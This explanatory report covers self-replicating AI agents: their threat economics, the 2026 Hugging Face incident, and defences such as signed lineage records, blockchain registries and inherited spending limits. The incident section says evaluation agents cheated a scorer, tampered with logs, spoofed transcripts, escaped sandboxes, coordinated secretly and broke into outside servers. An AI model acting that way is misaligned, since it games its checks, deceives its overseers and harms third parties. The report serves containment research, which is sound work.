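Self-replication helps an attacker who can't pay for enough machines, or who expects the police to seize them. Agents that find their own machines could also keep running after the people who released them were imprisoned. A ransom scheme would probably be less profitable with no one to collect the money, but an attack meant only to disrupt wouldn't depend on collecting any.

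How much extra copies help depends on the task. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds is 63 per cent, provided their chances are independent. If they all run on the same model and overlook the same flaw, the chance may stay close to 1 per cent. In weapons work, an attacker may also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which extra copies would not supply by themselves. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so replication seems more useful there.

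Some attacks need many machines but hardly any intelligence. Criminals use ordinary botnets to send spam, distribute malware and flood websites with traffic. If two million hijacked devices each sent 10 megabits per second, the total would be 20 terabits per second, even if the devices ran a language model very slowly. An AI that was good at finding such devices could therefore seriously threaten online services even if its copies were nearly useless for anything else.

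### The size of models and the cost of running them

Sceptics have argued that AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief who doubted that the television-box test was a security crisis, also saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News. His suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic sells closed models and was warning about small open ones, but it doesn't justify rejecting the evidence without checking it.

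The traffic objection is strong for large models. Sending the 119 GB of weights in Palisade's tests would take about 13 hours over a household connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. An internet provider could easily notice a television box doing this. But a model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, is about 4.5 GB and would take only half an hour to send. Copies that download public weights would also look more like ordinary users.

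Hijacking cheap devices is a very inefficient way to obtain computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimate that two million television boxes are equivalent to about 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for 100 to 160 dollars an hour at Palisade's prices. The advantage for the agents is that defenders couldn't shut them all down by stopping one payment or contacting one company.

Replicators would need better machines for serious intellectual work. Zhou and Freeman warn that future ones might attack data-centre processors, but The Korea Times notes that their experiments did not show this. The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly weakens the cost objection, since it ran open-weight models on machines it had taken over, at the owners' expense. But a data centre's owner has more reason than a household to look for intruders, because an hour of an H100 processor's time is worth several dollars.

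Another objection, from an OpenClaw user who ran an agent for research in early 2026, was that only the leading closed models could run such agents well, and that these models were too passive to start spreading by themselves. The user expected open models to catch up within six to nine months, after which anyone could remove their safeguards. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.2 could complete Anthropic's simplified replication test. Closed-model providers can therefore no longer prevent all capable replicators by refusing to serve them, though GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on most machines.

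### Defenders with better tools

Defenders should usually have more resources than a rogue population of agents. They can use the latest models, rent computing power openly and examine the machines they own. They can also share information about an attack and release an update that fixes thousands of machines at once. A rogue agent has to spend part of its effort on hiding and earning money.

Better tools protect only the people who use them. A large company may repair a flaw within hours, while the owner of a cheap television box may never learn that it has one. Repairing one known flaw can stop a conventional worm such as WannaCry, but it would not be enough against an adaptive worm like the one Guan and colleagues built.

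A more troubling problem is that the attacker may be the strongest model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable research model that the company had not released was mainly responsible for the July incident. Hugging Face and others outside OpenAI could not use that model to defend themselves.

Some people have proposed defensive agents that would hunt for harmful ones, like an immune system. If the defensive agents had to compete for resources on equal terms, they would be at a disadvantage because they would spend effort on something other than survival. People could offset this by funding them and denying resources to the harmful agents. But defensive agents that copied themselves could also change over generations, much as immune cells can become cancerous, so it would be safer if they could not reproduce.

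### Would independent agents trade or steal?

One participant in an online discussion about replicating agents argued that most of them would be welcome, because fraud, theft and blackmail make up a small part of the economy compared with voluntary trade. If this stays true, most agents that survive will do so by selling things people want. An agent that translates documents cheaply and pays for its own server need not threaten anyone.

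This is a good reply to the idea that independence by itself makes an agent dangerous, but it is less reassuring about the worst agents. If 99 per cent of a million agents traded honestly, the remaining 10,000 could still do a lot of damage, and the honest majority would make them harder to find. Honest agents would also create a market for services that don't require a human customer, such as hosting and payment, and dishonest agents could use those services too.

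Human crime is also an imperfect comparison, because people are deterred partly by having only one body and one reputation, while an agent can leave copies elsewhere and open new accounts. Whether theft is profitable for agents would depend on how quickly hosts and payment companies remove the thieves. If they do so reliably, agents should do better by trading, as in Hendrycks's argument that detectable offences are a poor strategy.

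Trade isn't always harmless, either. An agent could respect every contract while taking over more and more work and buying influence with the proceeds. Hendrycks would still call such an agent selfish. The trade argument is a good reason to worry less about theft and hacking, but it offers little reason to worry less about people gradually losing economic power.

### A nuisance that might serve as a warning

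The writer who introduced the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that copy only their files thinks they are probably not an existential threat. The writer expects harms such as cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. Criminals already do all this, but agents could do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. The writer compares the agents to computer viruses, which are costly to fight but have never endangered civilisation.

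In March 2026, the writer estimated a less than 20 per cent chance that such agents would cause serious harm that year, not counting scams started by people, and expected to keep revising the figure. The estimate relied partly on the fact that few companies offered good enough models, and each could refuse to serve the agents. The writer expects the threat to grow as open models improve, and eventually to merge with the threat from agents that carry their own weights.

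One reader thought this was too optimistic, arguing that a varied population of agents under evolutionary pressure might become dangerous even if no single agent could improve itself, and that it would bypass most of AI companies' safety work. The writer replied that many evolutionary lineages go extinct, and that the outcome depends on unknowns such as how often a changed agent does better than its parent. The reply seems fair, particularly since Spore.fun's line shrank after two generations of growth, though one failed line is weak evidence about the thousands that might follow.

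Several people in the discussion thought weak replicators could be useful. If they appear before capable ones, defenders can practise, researchers can study them, and the public can see that AI agents sometimes act against people's wishes. One participant suggested that good early defences might be a mistake because they would keep people from being suitably alarmed.

That suggestion seems too risky, because nobody could be sure that the replicators allowed to spread would remain weak. The more modest hope, that weak replicators will serve as a rehearsal, also has limits. People learn from the replicators they catch, and may learn little about the ones that hide well. A few easy victories could make defenders overconfident. The writer also doubted that the public would react as rationally as the idea requires.

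### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most important real case so far of many agents acting together beyond their instructions. It began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had placed agents with reduced safeguards in separate sandboxes meant to keep them apart and off the internet. The agents found ways to communicate, exploited flaws in their shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into outside systems.

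Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

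The agents seem to have been trying to get better scores. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, explains in a summary that within four hours they discovered a universal way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days researching how to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. On this account, the attack grew out of an attempt to understand how the scorer worked.

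The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents justified the "sacrifice" of individuals for the benefit of the "collective". They also passed their work on to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. This is some evidence for the worry that copies of a model would cooperate closely. It also shows that a project can continue after the agents that started it are gone, if later agents can read what the earlier ones wrote.

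However, the incident does not show a self-sustaining population of replicating agents. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) describes coordination across separate evaluation runs that OpenAI had started for its own purposes, using models and machines it was paying for. The "generations" in Semafor's report seem to be later groups of agents that took over unfinished work, not offspring created by earlier ones. Running code on someone else's server is also different from keeping a complete agent running there. The reproduction number of these agents is therefore unknown and cannot be inferred from how many there were.

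The incident also does not show that the agents wanted to survive or escape in general. A system that tries very hard to complete a task may communicate secretly, hide information or attack the scorer because these things help with the task. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent trying equally hard to keep a business running could copy itself as a precaution.

The attack revealed how large the risk of AI escaping human control already was, although analysts cited by Semafor say that it significantly increases that risk. The attack is direct evidence against the assumptions that separate sandboxes keep agents apart and that a leading AI company would quickly notice if they didn't. It also weakens confidence in records that agents can alter, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

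One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI responded by delaying the release of a new model, and in late August it was still holding back some work on its models. This gives some support to the idea that early failures can prompt caution. But OpenAI could examine its own agents and let investigators in, while a replicator spread across strangers' machines would leave much less evidence.

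### What would raise or lower concern

Further observations could settle some of these disagreements.

| What to watch | Concern should rise if | Concern should fall if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete replication | A model that fits on common hardware installs itself on machines with ordinary defences | Small models still fail well after the end of 2026, when Anthropic expects them to match GLM-5.2 |
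| Survival outside tests | Copies last for weeks and replace their losses without human help | Copies soon lose their money, accounts or machines |
| Copying without orders | Agents do it during ordinary work | They don't do it even when they have the ability and the opportunity |
| Change over generations | Descendants spread better than their ancestors, or keep shedding the same limits | Changes are mostly harmful to the agents or have no effect |
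| Takedowns | Populations return after defenders remove them | Defenders find nearly every copy and the population stays gone |

Whether agents can survive outside tests matters most, because the arguments about shutdown and large populations both depend on it. A lack of sightings could mean either that no such agents exist or that nobody has noticed them. Defenders could test which is more likely by placing harmless test agents on machines whose owners agree, and checking how many the usual monitoring finds. If monitoring found only 10 per cent of them, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all of ten real replicators. If it found 90 per cent, it would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten, provided that real replicators were no better at hiding than the test agents.

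## Recording which agent created which

When an agent causes harm, investigators need to know who created it and whether related agents are running elsewhere. A lineage record, a signed entry that names an agent's parent, lets outsiders check part of that history. OurArk's agents already record their descent, but someone could alter the record undetected. Signatures and a public ledger would make such changes detectable.

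In the bachelor's thesis *Proof-of-Descendancy* (Delft University of Technology), Ahmed (2026) designs lineage records for self-replicating OpenClaw agents. Holding a key doesn't show whether an agent is an authorised descendant, an unauthorised copy or an impostor. Ahmed wants to tell them apart without a central company or registry that every agent would have to trust.

### Following a family back to its origin

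Suppose a company runs agent A and publishes A's public key. A creates B, B creates C, and C asks to join a network that admits only A's descendants. Each agent has its own pair of keys. A check based on certificates signed by parents could work like this:

1. A signs a certificate that contains B's public key, B's rights (including whether it may have children) and an expiry date.
2. B signs a similar certificate for C.
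3. C sends both certificates to the network and signs a random number that the network has just chosen. This shows that C has the private key that goes with its certificate and hasn't merely copied the certificate.
4. The network uses the public key in B's certificate to check B's signature on C's certificate. It then uses the key that the company published to check A's signature on B's.
5. The network looks up whether anyone has revoked either certificate, and admits or refuses C.

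The same procedure works for any number of generations. Let pk₀ be the public key of the trusted origin, cᵢ the certificate of the agent in generation i, which contains that agent's public key pkᵢ, and σᵢ its parent's signature. A record that goes back n generations is valid if

$$\text{Verify}(pk_{i-1},\, c_i,\, \sigma_i) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

and if every certificate is still in force. An impostor that claims to be B's child will fail at the first step back, because it can't produce B's signature.

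Web browsers check websites in a similar way, but only a limited number of organisations can issue certificates that browsers accept. In Ahmed's design, any agent with permission to reproduce can issue them, so anyone who steals one such agent's key can create any number of false descendants.

In other designs, a central body issues the credentials. *Clawdentity* (Vemula, 2026) proposes credentials that a registry issues to each agent and can revoke. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that has no official standing. A registry can keep a complete list of the credentials it has issued, which scattered parent agents can't do. But new agents can't get credentials if the registry is offline, and whoever controls the registry decides which agents can have an identity.

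### One key for each descendant

Ahmed uses hierarchical deterministic keys to keep the family's keys separate. This method comes from Bitcoin wallets and calculates many keys from one. In its basic form, the private key of child number i is

$$k_i = k + t_i \pmod n,$$

where k is the parent's private key and n is a large fixed number. The software calculates tᵢ from the parent's public key, the child's number and an extra value called the chain code. Somebody who has the parent's public key and the chain code can work out the child's public key, but not its private key. Dijkhuis (2026), in *Hierarchical Deterministic Keys*, another Internet-Draft, describes a similar arrangement for digital wallets, in which an issuer can calculate a wallet's new public keys but only the wallet can use the private ones.

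A child that knows tᵢ can also subtract it from its own private key to obtain its parent's. Bitcoin's "hardened" variant prevents this by using the parent's private key to calculate tᵢ. In both variants, however, a parent can calculate its child's private key and sign messages as the child. If the child is supposed to be independent, it seems safer for it to generate its own key pair and give its parent only the public key to certify.

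### What the prototype showed

Ahmed's prototype connected these checks to OpenClaw and to IPv8, a peer-to-peer identity network. In tests, it accepted valid records and rejected the malformed and adversarial ones, and the result could influence whether OpenClaw admitted an agent. This is good evidence that the parts work together but weaker evidence of security, because a system's designer rarely thinks of every attack that others will try.

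The proof's size and checking time increased predictably with the number of generations. In a design like this, both should grow roughly linearly, since each generation adds one certificate and one signature to check. If each generation added 620 bytes, a record of 100 generations would take up 62 KB, more than the roughly 50 KB of files that define an agent. That is still a small download, and an ordinary computer could check 100 signatures in a fraction of a second. A lineage that made a new generation every 28 hours would reach 100 generations in about four months.

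### Anchoring births in Bitcoin

Signatures alone can't prove when an agent was created. Suppose a thief steals B's key on Friday and uses it to sign a certificate dated the previous Monday. The company can't catch the forgery by rejecting B's certificates dated after Friday, because the forged one has an earlier date.

Anchoring can expose backdated certificates. At regular intervals, somebody collects the new certificates into a batch and publishes a short fingerprint of the whole batch in Bitcoin's blockchain. If a certificate dated Monday isn't in any batch from around that time, a verifier has a reason to reject it.

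The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any file into a number of fixed length, usually 32 bytes. In practice, nobody can find two files that produce the same hash. To build a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree), the software hashes every certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. That last hash is the root. For four births with hashes h₁ to h₄,

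$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big).$$

To prove that the third birth is in the batch, its agent supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier calculates h₃ from the certificate, combines it with the two supplied hashes, and compares the result with the root in Bitcoin. Doubling the size of the batch adds one hash to the proof. According to Lisk, a blockchain project, a proof for N items needs at most log₂ N hashes. A batch of 1,024 births therefore needs 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and a batch of about a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

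A batch of birth records needs only one Bitcoin transaction, however many births it contains. If a transaction cost 2 dollars, recording 1,024 births separately would cost 2,048 dollars, while recording them in one batch would cost 2 dollars, or about a fifth of a cent per birth.

Batching also reduces the number of signatures needed when a central authority issues the credentials. In *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)*, an Internet-Draft by Burls (2026), the authority signs only the root of each batch's tree, and each agent carries a short proof that its credential is in the batch. The signatures are designed to withstand quantum computers and take up 3,309 bytes each, so signing 1,024 credentials individually would produce about 3.4 MB of signatures.

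Anyone can publish a root in Bitcoin, even one for a batch of forged records. Ahmed therefore relies on the parent's signature as evidence of authorisation, and uses the published root only as evidence that nobody has changed the record since.

The prototype used a simulated version of Bitcoin, so it did not test real fees or delays. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and people often wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before they treat an entry as final. In Palisade's simulation, the number of copies doubled every 53 minutes. At that speed, B could create a child before the record of its own creation was final, and a network would have to make the child wait or rely on the signatures alone.

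### Identity and descent on Ethereum

Developers on Ethereum put more of the record on the blockchain itself. The proposed standard for numbered agent identities described earlier is called ERC-8004. It came into use on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, according to *ERC-8004 On-Chain Identity Standard for AI Agents* (2026), a page by Cobo, a company that sells agent wallets. Antoine's *The Agent Franchise Model* (2026), an article on the blog of a company that makes tools for reading blockchains, reports that more than 10,000 agents had registered by April.

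Besides the identity registry, Ethereum's proposal has a registry for clients' feedback and another for independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's owner could add the parent agent's ID number as optional data, but the proposal has no way to check that the parent agreed. The identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could keep the ID number and the good reviews but replace the agent.

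*ERC-8170*, a draft standard from February 2026, includes records of descent. It represents each agent as an NFT, a unique token on a blockchain, and the agent holds its own key. According to *ERC-8171 Assigned + Developer Resources*, a forum post by the developers, the agent must sign its approval before anyone can clone it. Nobody can then attach a child to a well-known agent without using that agent's key.

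According to Antoine, when one agent creates another, the blockchain records the parent's number, the child's number, the child's owner and a hash of the parent's memory at that moment. In one example, agent 1 produces agents 45 and 46, and agent 45 later produces agent 89. Anyone can reconstruct this family tree from the public log. The hash lets a buyer check that an archived memory file is the one the parent had, but it doesn't show that the child ever loaded the file.

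The developers are considering whether to let an owner sign for an agent that can't use a key itself. This would bring simpler agents into the system, but the record would show only the owner's approval. The developers have also asked for advice on tracking descent at scale.

Antoine points out that no standard links families across blockchains, so a parent agent on one has no recorded connection to its child on another. Certificates like Ahmed's avoid this problem because an agent can carry them anywhere.

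### Finding the person responsible

A record of which agent created which is of limited use to a victim unless it leads to someone liable for the damage. COAI Research's *Agent Lineage* describes a registry designed to do this, called Agent Registry. Each entry gives the agent's parent, its generation number and its *Haftungsperson*, the German term for the person or organisation liable for it. If an agent's grandchild causes harm, an investigator can follow the entries back to the original agent and its *Haftungsperson*.

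The contract checks that the parent exists and is active, that the family hasn't exceeded a maximum depth, and that no other agent has registered the same wallet. It doesn't check for the parent's signature, so unless the software requires one elsewhere, a stranger could register an agent as the child of somebody else's. The contract also accepts any valid address for the responsible person (*Haftungsperson*). COAI Research's software fills in the parent's by default, but someone who writes to the contract directly can enter a different one, so an entry could lead to a person who has never heard of the agent.

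Concordium's *The Agent Registry, Explained* presents a different registry, on a blockchain where every account belongs to a person or business with a verified identity. This makes a false name harder to use, though a criminal could still pay someone else to open an account. Concordium criticises ERC-8004 for not identifying the person or business responsible for an agent, which is fair, though Concordium has a rival product.

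COAI Research's *Governance* describes Agent Registry as a prototype on a test network. A single owner can appoint and remove regulators and change the maximum depth, an arrangement COAI Research considers unacceptable for a real system. COAI Research's *The Handelsregister Analogy*, named after Germany's commercial register, says registration is voluntary for now. COAI Research hopes that hosting companies will first favour registered agents and later refuse unregistered ones, before the law makes registration compulsory.

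### Children with more than one parent

Both ERC-8170, as Antoine describes it, and Agent Registry record one parent for each child, but an agent can have more than one. *Two AI agents just had a child*, a post by the makers of a service called Progenly, describes how a language model combined the exported memories of two agents into a new agent. The service issued a signed birth certificate that named both parents.

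A registry could record several parents for each child, though a verifier would then have to check every branch of the child's ancestry. The registry still wouldn't show notes that unrelated agents pass to each other, so investigators would also need a history of each agent's files.

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid record proves that someone with the parent's private key authorised the child's key. If nobody has stolen or shared the parent's key, this means the parent authorised the child. The table applies this to the family of A, B and C.

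| Situation | Does C's record pass the check? | What else could reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider edits C's certificate to give it more rights | No | Nothing else is necessary |
| C is harmful from birth | Yes | Tests before birth and monitoring afterwards |
| C's code or instructions change after birth | Yes | A fresh check of its files by something C can't control |
| A thief uses C's key | Yes, until someone revokes the certificate | Activity from two places at once |
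| B has other children that it never recorded | Yes | Searches of machines, accounts and payments |

Like the thief, an exact copy of C passes if it has C's private key. A parent could therefore hide a child by sharing the parent's key with it, so giving every descendant its own key works only if the parent cooperates.

Keys are harder to copy if they are kept in hardware. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft, would tie an agent's identity to a chip whose private key nobody can extract or clone. But an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the chip sign things. The key also identifies the machine rather than the agent, so an agent that moves to a new host can't keep its identity. IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), another Internet-Draft, allows an old key and a new one to sign an agreement that the new key continues the same identity, so that an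 agent that changes its key doesn't look newly created.

To detect changes in the code, a parent could include a hash of the child's files in the certificate. The hash would show which files the parent approved, but not which files the child's machine is running. A hash of the child's memory would stop matching as soon as the child wrote a new note, so this check is most useful for files that should not change, such as safety rules.

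*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a preprint, addresses the same gap for the model. Existing cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular output, but they don't connect the model to an agent's identity. The preprint makes this connection by calculating the weights from the agent's private key:

$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk),$$

where W is the weights, sk is the private key and HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. The agent can then prove that its model matches its key without revealing the key. This would be hard to add to today's agents, because their weights come from training and have nothing to do with their keys. The proof also wouldn't cover an agent's instructions.

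Unrecorded children are the most serious gap for containment. Suppose that every agent, recorded or not, creates two recorded children and one unrecorded child. After five generations, the newest generation has 3⁵ = 243 agents, but only 2⁵ = 32 have a complete record back to the origin. The public family tree would look consistent even though 87 per cent of that generation was missing. A hash tree doesn't help, because it can prove that a birth is in a batch but not that the batch contains every birth.

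### Should a child inherit its parent's reputation?

A parent agent's track record is some evidence about its child, especially if the two share the same model and files. Ignoring it would force a careful copy of a reliable agent to start with no customers. But if the child inherited the parent's full reputation, the owner of one trusted agent could create thousands more overnight and sell them to anyone.

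In ERC-8170, the child inherits its ancestry but starts with no reputation or certifications. Antoine compares this to a franchise, where a new shop gets the company's methods but must earn its own customers' trust. TrustChain Trust likewise gives an identity a trust score of zero if no chain of genuine interactions links it to a set of trusted participants, so a valid record of descent isn't enough by itself to earn trust.

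It would also be possible to give the parent's history a small weight. Suppose the parent completed 900 of 1,000 jobs satisfactorily, and its child has completed s of n. With a weight of w on the parent's history, the child's estimated success rate is

$$\frac{900w + s}{1000w + n}.$$

| Weight on the parent's history | Estimate at birth | Estimate after 10 successes in 20 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
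| None (w = 0) | No estimate | 50% |
| Small (w = 0.02) | 90% | 70% |
| Full (w = 1) | 90% | 89% |

Full inheritance almost completely hides the child's poor performance. The small weight gives the child a good start, but its own results soon matter just as much. The best weight would depend on how much children differ from their parents.

A child's conduct could also affect its parent's reputation. ERC-8170 leaves this to whoever evaluates the agents. Antoine warns that someone could therefore use children to do harm while the parent keeps its high score. If a child's misconduct lowered the parent's score, parents (or their owners) would have a reason to be careful about what they create. But this would be fair only if the parent had approved creating the child. In a registry that didn't require the parent's signature, someone could lower a competitor's score by registering a badly behaved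 agent as its child.

Records of descent would also help counter fake reviews. Ethereum's proposal acknowledges that people can use fake identities to inflate an agent's reputation. A rating service could discount 100 favourable reviews of an agent if records showed that they all came from its descendants.

### Who can see the family tree

A public family tree of agents can reveal a lot about their owner. COAI Research gives the example of a research coordinator whose children collect data, write reports and review papers, and whose grandchildren do narrower jobs such as copying material from websites. A competitor who could see such a tree might work out how a company is organised, or notice that it is about to start a new project. The entries are also permanent, while European law gives people the right to have some personal data erased. That right is hard to reconcile with a public ledger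 that links a liable person to every agent.

Anchoring is more private because only the root of the hash tree appears in Bitcoin. A verifier sees the certificates that an agent presents and a few hashes, but learns nothing else about the family. But investigators can't reconstruct the family tree from public information, which ERC-8170 allows, so they need somebody who has kept the certificates and is willing to hand them over.

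Keys that outsiders can't link to each other would protect privacy further, but they would also make it easier for related agents to pose as unrelated. A better compromise might be a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Concordium uses such proofs to keep its users' identities private. An agent might similarly prove that it descends from an approved origin without showing which agents came in between. To trace a harmful agent, an authority would still need a way to obtain the hidden names, and people would have to trust it not to misuse that access.

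The memory a child agent inherits may be more sensitive than the record of its lineage. ERC-8170 stores encrypted memories on public file networks. According to Antoine, the key that protects the encryption is a hash of the contract's address, the token's number, the owner's address and a counter of past transfers. All four are visible on the blockchain, so anyone could calculate the key and read the agent's memory unless the draft adds a secret input that Antoine's formula omits.

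## Limiting what offspring may do and how many there may be

A lineage record can show which agent created another, but it doesn't limit what the new agent does. Owners usually set limits one account at a time, for example by capping a wallet's spending at 100 euros or making an access token expire on Friday. If an agent creates a child with a separate account, those limits don't apply to the child, so the agent can use the child to get around them without breaking any rule on its own account.

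Suppose a company's software lets every new agent spend up to 100 euros of the company's money. An agent that has used up its 100 euros can start a child, which can spend another 100. The agent might do this for an innocent reason, such as finishing a large job.

The loophole exists in systems where an agent holds a key or token that it can hand to a copy, as the self-sovereign agents of Qu and colleagues do. In *ERC-8370*, a draft standard for Ethereum, Mekaoui (2026) originally suggested that agents could also use it to escape limits set under another draft, ERC-8226. But ERC-8226 ties each mandate (the set of limits under which an agent may act) to one agent and one principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A child has no authority until the principal grants it some, so an agent gains nothing by reproducing. Mekaoui accepted this correction.

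ERC-8226's rule is safer, but the principal has to authorise every child. ERC-8370 is for agents whose children need to start work immediately.

### A child within its parent's limits

In ERC-8370, each agent has a mandate whose clauses include a spending cap, a list of permitted payees, an expiry date and a counter of remaining generations. When an agent tries to create a child, a smart contract compares the two mandates and blocks the creation if the child's is wider than the parent's in any clause. Mekaoui writes this rule as child ⊆ parent.

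For example, a parent might be allowed to pay suppliers A, B and C, spend up to 100 euros, act until 31 December and have four more generations of descendants. It could create a child that is allowed to pay A and B, spend up to 60 euros, act until 30 November and have three more generations. It could not create a child that is allowed to pay supplier D, even with a cap of 1 euro.

If every child's list of payees contains only payees on its parent's list, every later descendant's list contains only payees on the original agent's list. Mekaoui points out that the contract can therefore check a payment against the agent's own list without checking its ancestors' lists. The contract has to search up the family tree only to see whether an ancestor has been frozen, since that can happen after the child is created. In a test, the contract rejected a child with a payee that was not on its parent's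 list and accepted one with a payee that was.

The mandate is part of the agent's on-chain identity, so changing a clause produces a different identity that other contracts don't recognise. The agent also can't transfer its identity to a new owner to escape the limits. This helps with the drift described earlier, because the contract would still apply a descendant's spending cap even if the descendant deleted every mention of the cap from its instructions.

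However, a clause offers no protection unless software enforces it. The draft includes a lease that an agent must renew to keep running, but Mekaoui found that the deployed contract stored this clause and passed it on to children but never checked it. Adding a way to renew the lease would also create the first exception to the principle that limits never loosen. Mekaoui proposes fixing the number and length of the lease periods at birth. With twelve 30-day periods, a guardian outside the agent could approve or refuse each new period, but the agent could never run for more than 360 days.

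Mekaoui surveyed 271 Ethereum proposals for *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) and found none that standardises this kind of inheritance. Mekaoui ranked the proposals by keywords and read only the highest-ranked ones in full. Mekaoui also discloses an interest as the developer of ERC-8370. Outside blockchains, *PEDIGREE*, an individual Internet-Draft, has a similar rule. It requires authority to narrow at each step of delegation and adds a ceiling that the operator controls.

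### Ten children with 100 euros each

Each child's spending cap can be within its parent's even if the family's total spending exceeds it. If a parent with a cap of 100 euros has ten children with the same cap, every child obeys the rule, but together they can spend 1,000 euros. Mekaoui acknowledges this and offers a divided budget as an optional extension.

The obvious solution is to count how much a parent has allocated to its children and stop at 100 euros. Mekaoui's contract did this, but a test showed that each child's own count started at zero, so the child could pass on its full cap again, and so could its own child. With a starting cap of 100, three generations had a combined limit of 300.

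| Rule | Most that ten children can spend | Most that a chain of three generations can spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each child's cap must fit inside its parent's | €1,000 | €300 |
| Each parent's allocations to its children must also fit inside its cap | €100 | €300 |
| Each allocation also reduces what the parent can spend | €100 | €100 |

Mekaoui concludes that each allocation has to count against the whole lineage. The rule in the last row would also work, because it treats authority like cash. A parent that gives its child 40 euros has 40 fewer to spend or give away.

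Another solution is for the whole family to share one counter. *ERC-8312*, a draft standard for keeping a running total of what agents have spent, includes this option. A shared counter is more flexible than a divided budget. If ten children share 100 euros, one can spend 15 when it has to, which a separate allowance of 10 would not allow. But one faulty child can use up the shared money, and every payment has to go through the same counter. Separate allowances therefore seem better for children that have little in common or might misbehave.

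Dividing a budget can leave money with children that no longer need it. A child that received 30 euros and spent 12 can return at most 18. Mekaoui proposes that the contract check this sum and confirm that the money goes to the child's real parent, because a false return could hide a payment to somebody else. The parent also needs a way to recover money from a child that has crashed. But the contract must not treat a frozen child as dead. If the parent took back the child's 18 euros and someone then unfroze the child, both might be able to spend the same money.

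### How large a family can get

ERC-8370's generation counter only counts down. An agent with a counter of four can have children with a counter of at most three, and an agent whose counter has reached zero can't have any. If every agent has three children, the largest possible family is

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.$$

More generally, with m children per agent and a counter of d, the family has at most 1 + m + m² + … + mᵈ members. With the same counter of four, ten children per agent would allow a family of 11,111. If each agent had its own spending cap of 100 euros, a family of 121 could spend 12,100 euros and a family of 11,111 could spend more than a million.

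The counter limits how deep the family tree can be but not how many children each agent has, so the family has no maximum size if siblings are unlimited. It still slows growth considerably. If every agent whose counter is above zero makes one child per period and nobody removes any, the number of agents k generations below the original after n periods is the binomial coefficient C(n, k). With a counter of four, the total is

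$$N(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{n}{k}.$$

After 30 periods there would be 31,931 agents with the counter, compared with about a billion without it. At 28 hours per copy, Anthropic's shortest estimate, 30 periods would take 35 days. The counter makes growth much slower than exponential, but 31,931 agents could still do a lot of damage.

A limit on the number of children has to specify which children count. If it counts only running children, a parent can indefinitely replace the ones that defenders remove. If it counts every child ever created, the family has a fixed maximum size, but a parent may be unable to replace a child that crashed because of an ordinary fault.

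Treating births as a budget too may be simpler. An agent with permission for 20 descendants could use one permission to create a child and pass some of the other 19 on to it. The original agent could never have more than 20 descendants, however the family divided the permissions. Unlike a generation counter, this would allow either a long line of single children or one large group of siblings, so the owner wouldn't have to guess which the work needs.

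A spending budget divided among a family of agents can also limit their number indirectly. If the family has 100 euros and each agent must rent a machine for 5 euros a day, the family can pay for 20 agents for one day or one agent for 20 days. This works only if the agents have no outside income and don't steal computing power.

### Dividing authority instead of copying it

Zhu and Wang's 2026 preprint, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, develops the idea of treating authority like cash into a full system. An external ledger records what each agent may do and how much of its budget remains. Changing an agent's code counts as creating a successor, because the new version might behave differently. When an agent splits into two or more successors (a "fork"), the ledger divides the parent's remaining authority among them and retires the parent in the same step.

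In the main example, an agent may spend 100 units and occupies one slot for submitting payments. It produces two successors with harmless changes to their code. A system that checks each successor separately would give both the full grant, because neither exceeds its parent's limits. Together they could spend 200 units and use two payment slots. If every agent split into two, the family's total authority would double each generation and reach 102,400 units after ten.

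Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the successors could receive 60 and 40 units, or any other amounts that add up to no more than 100. If the parent had already used 20, they would have to share the remaining 80. Only one successor could receive the payment slot.

The condition for a fork is

$$\bigoplus_{g \in N} \widehat{\alpha}_g \sqsubseteq \alpha_p(S),$$

where N is the set of children, α̂_g is the authority granted to child g, and α_p(S) is what their parent p has left at the moment of the fork. The symbol ⊕ means that the ledger adds up the children's budgets and slots and pools the kinds of action they may take. The symbol ⊑ means "no greater in any respect". In words, all the children together may not receive more than their parent still had.

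For a budget, this becomes

$$\sum_{g \in N} \widehat{b}_g \leq \widehat{b}_p - d_p,$$

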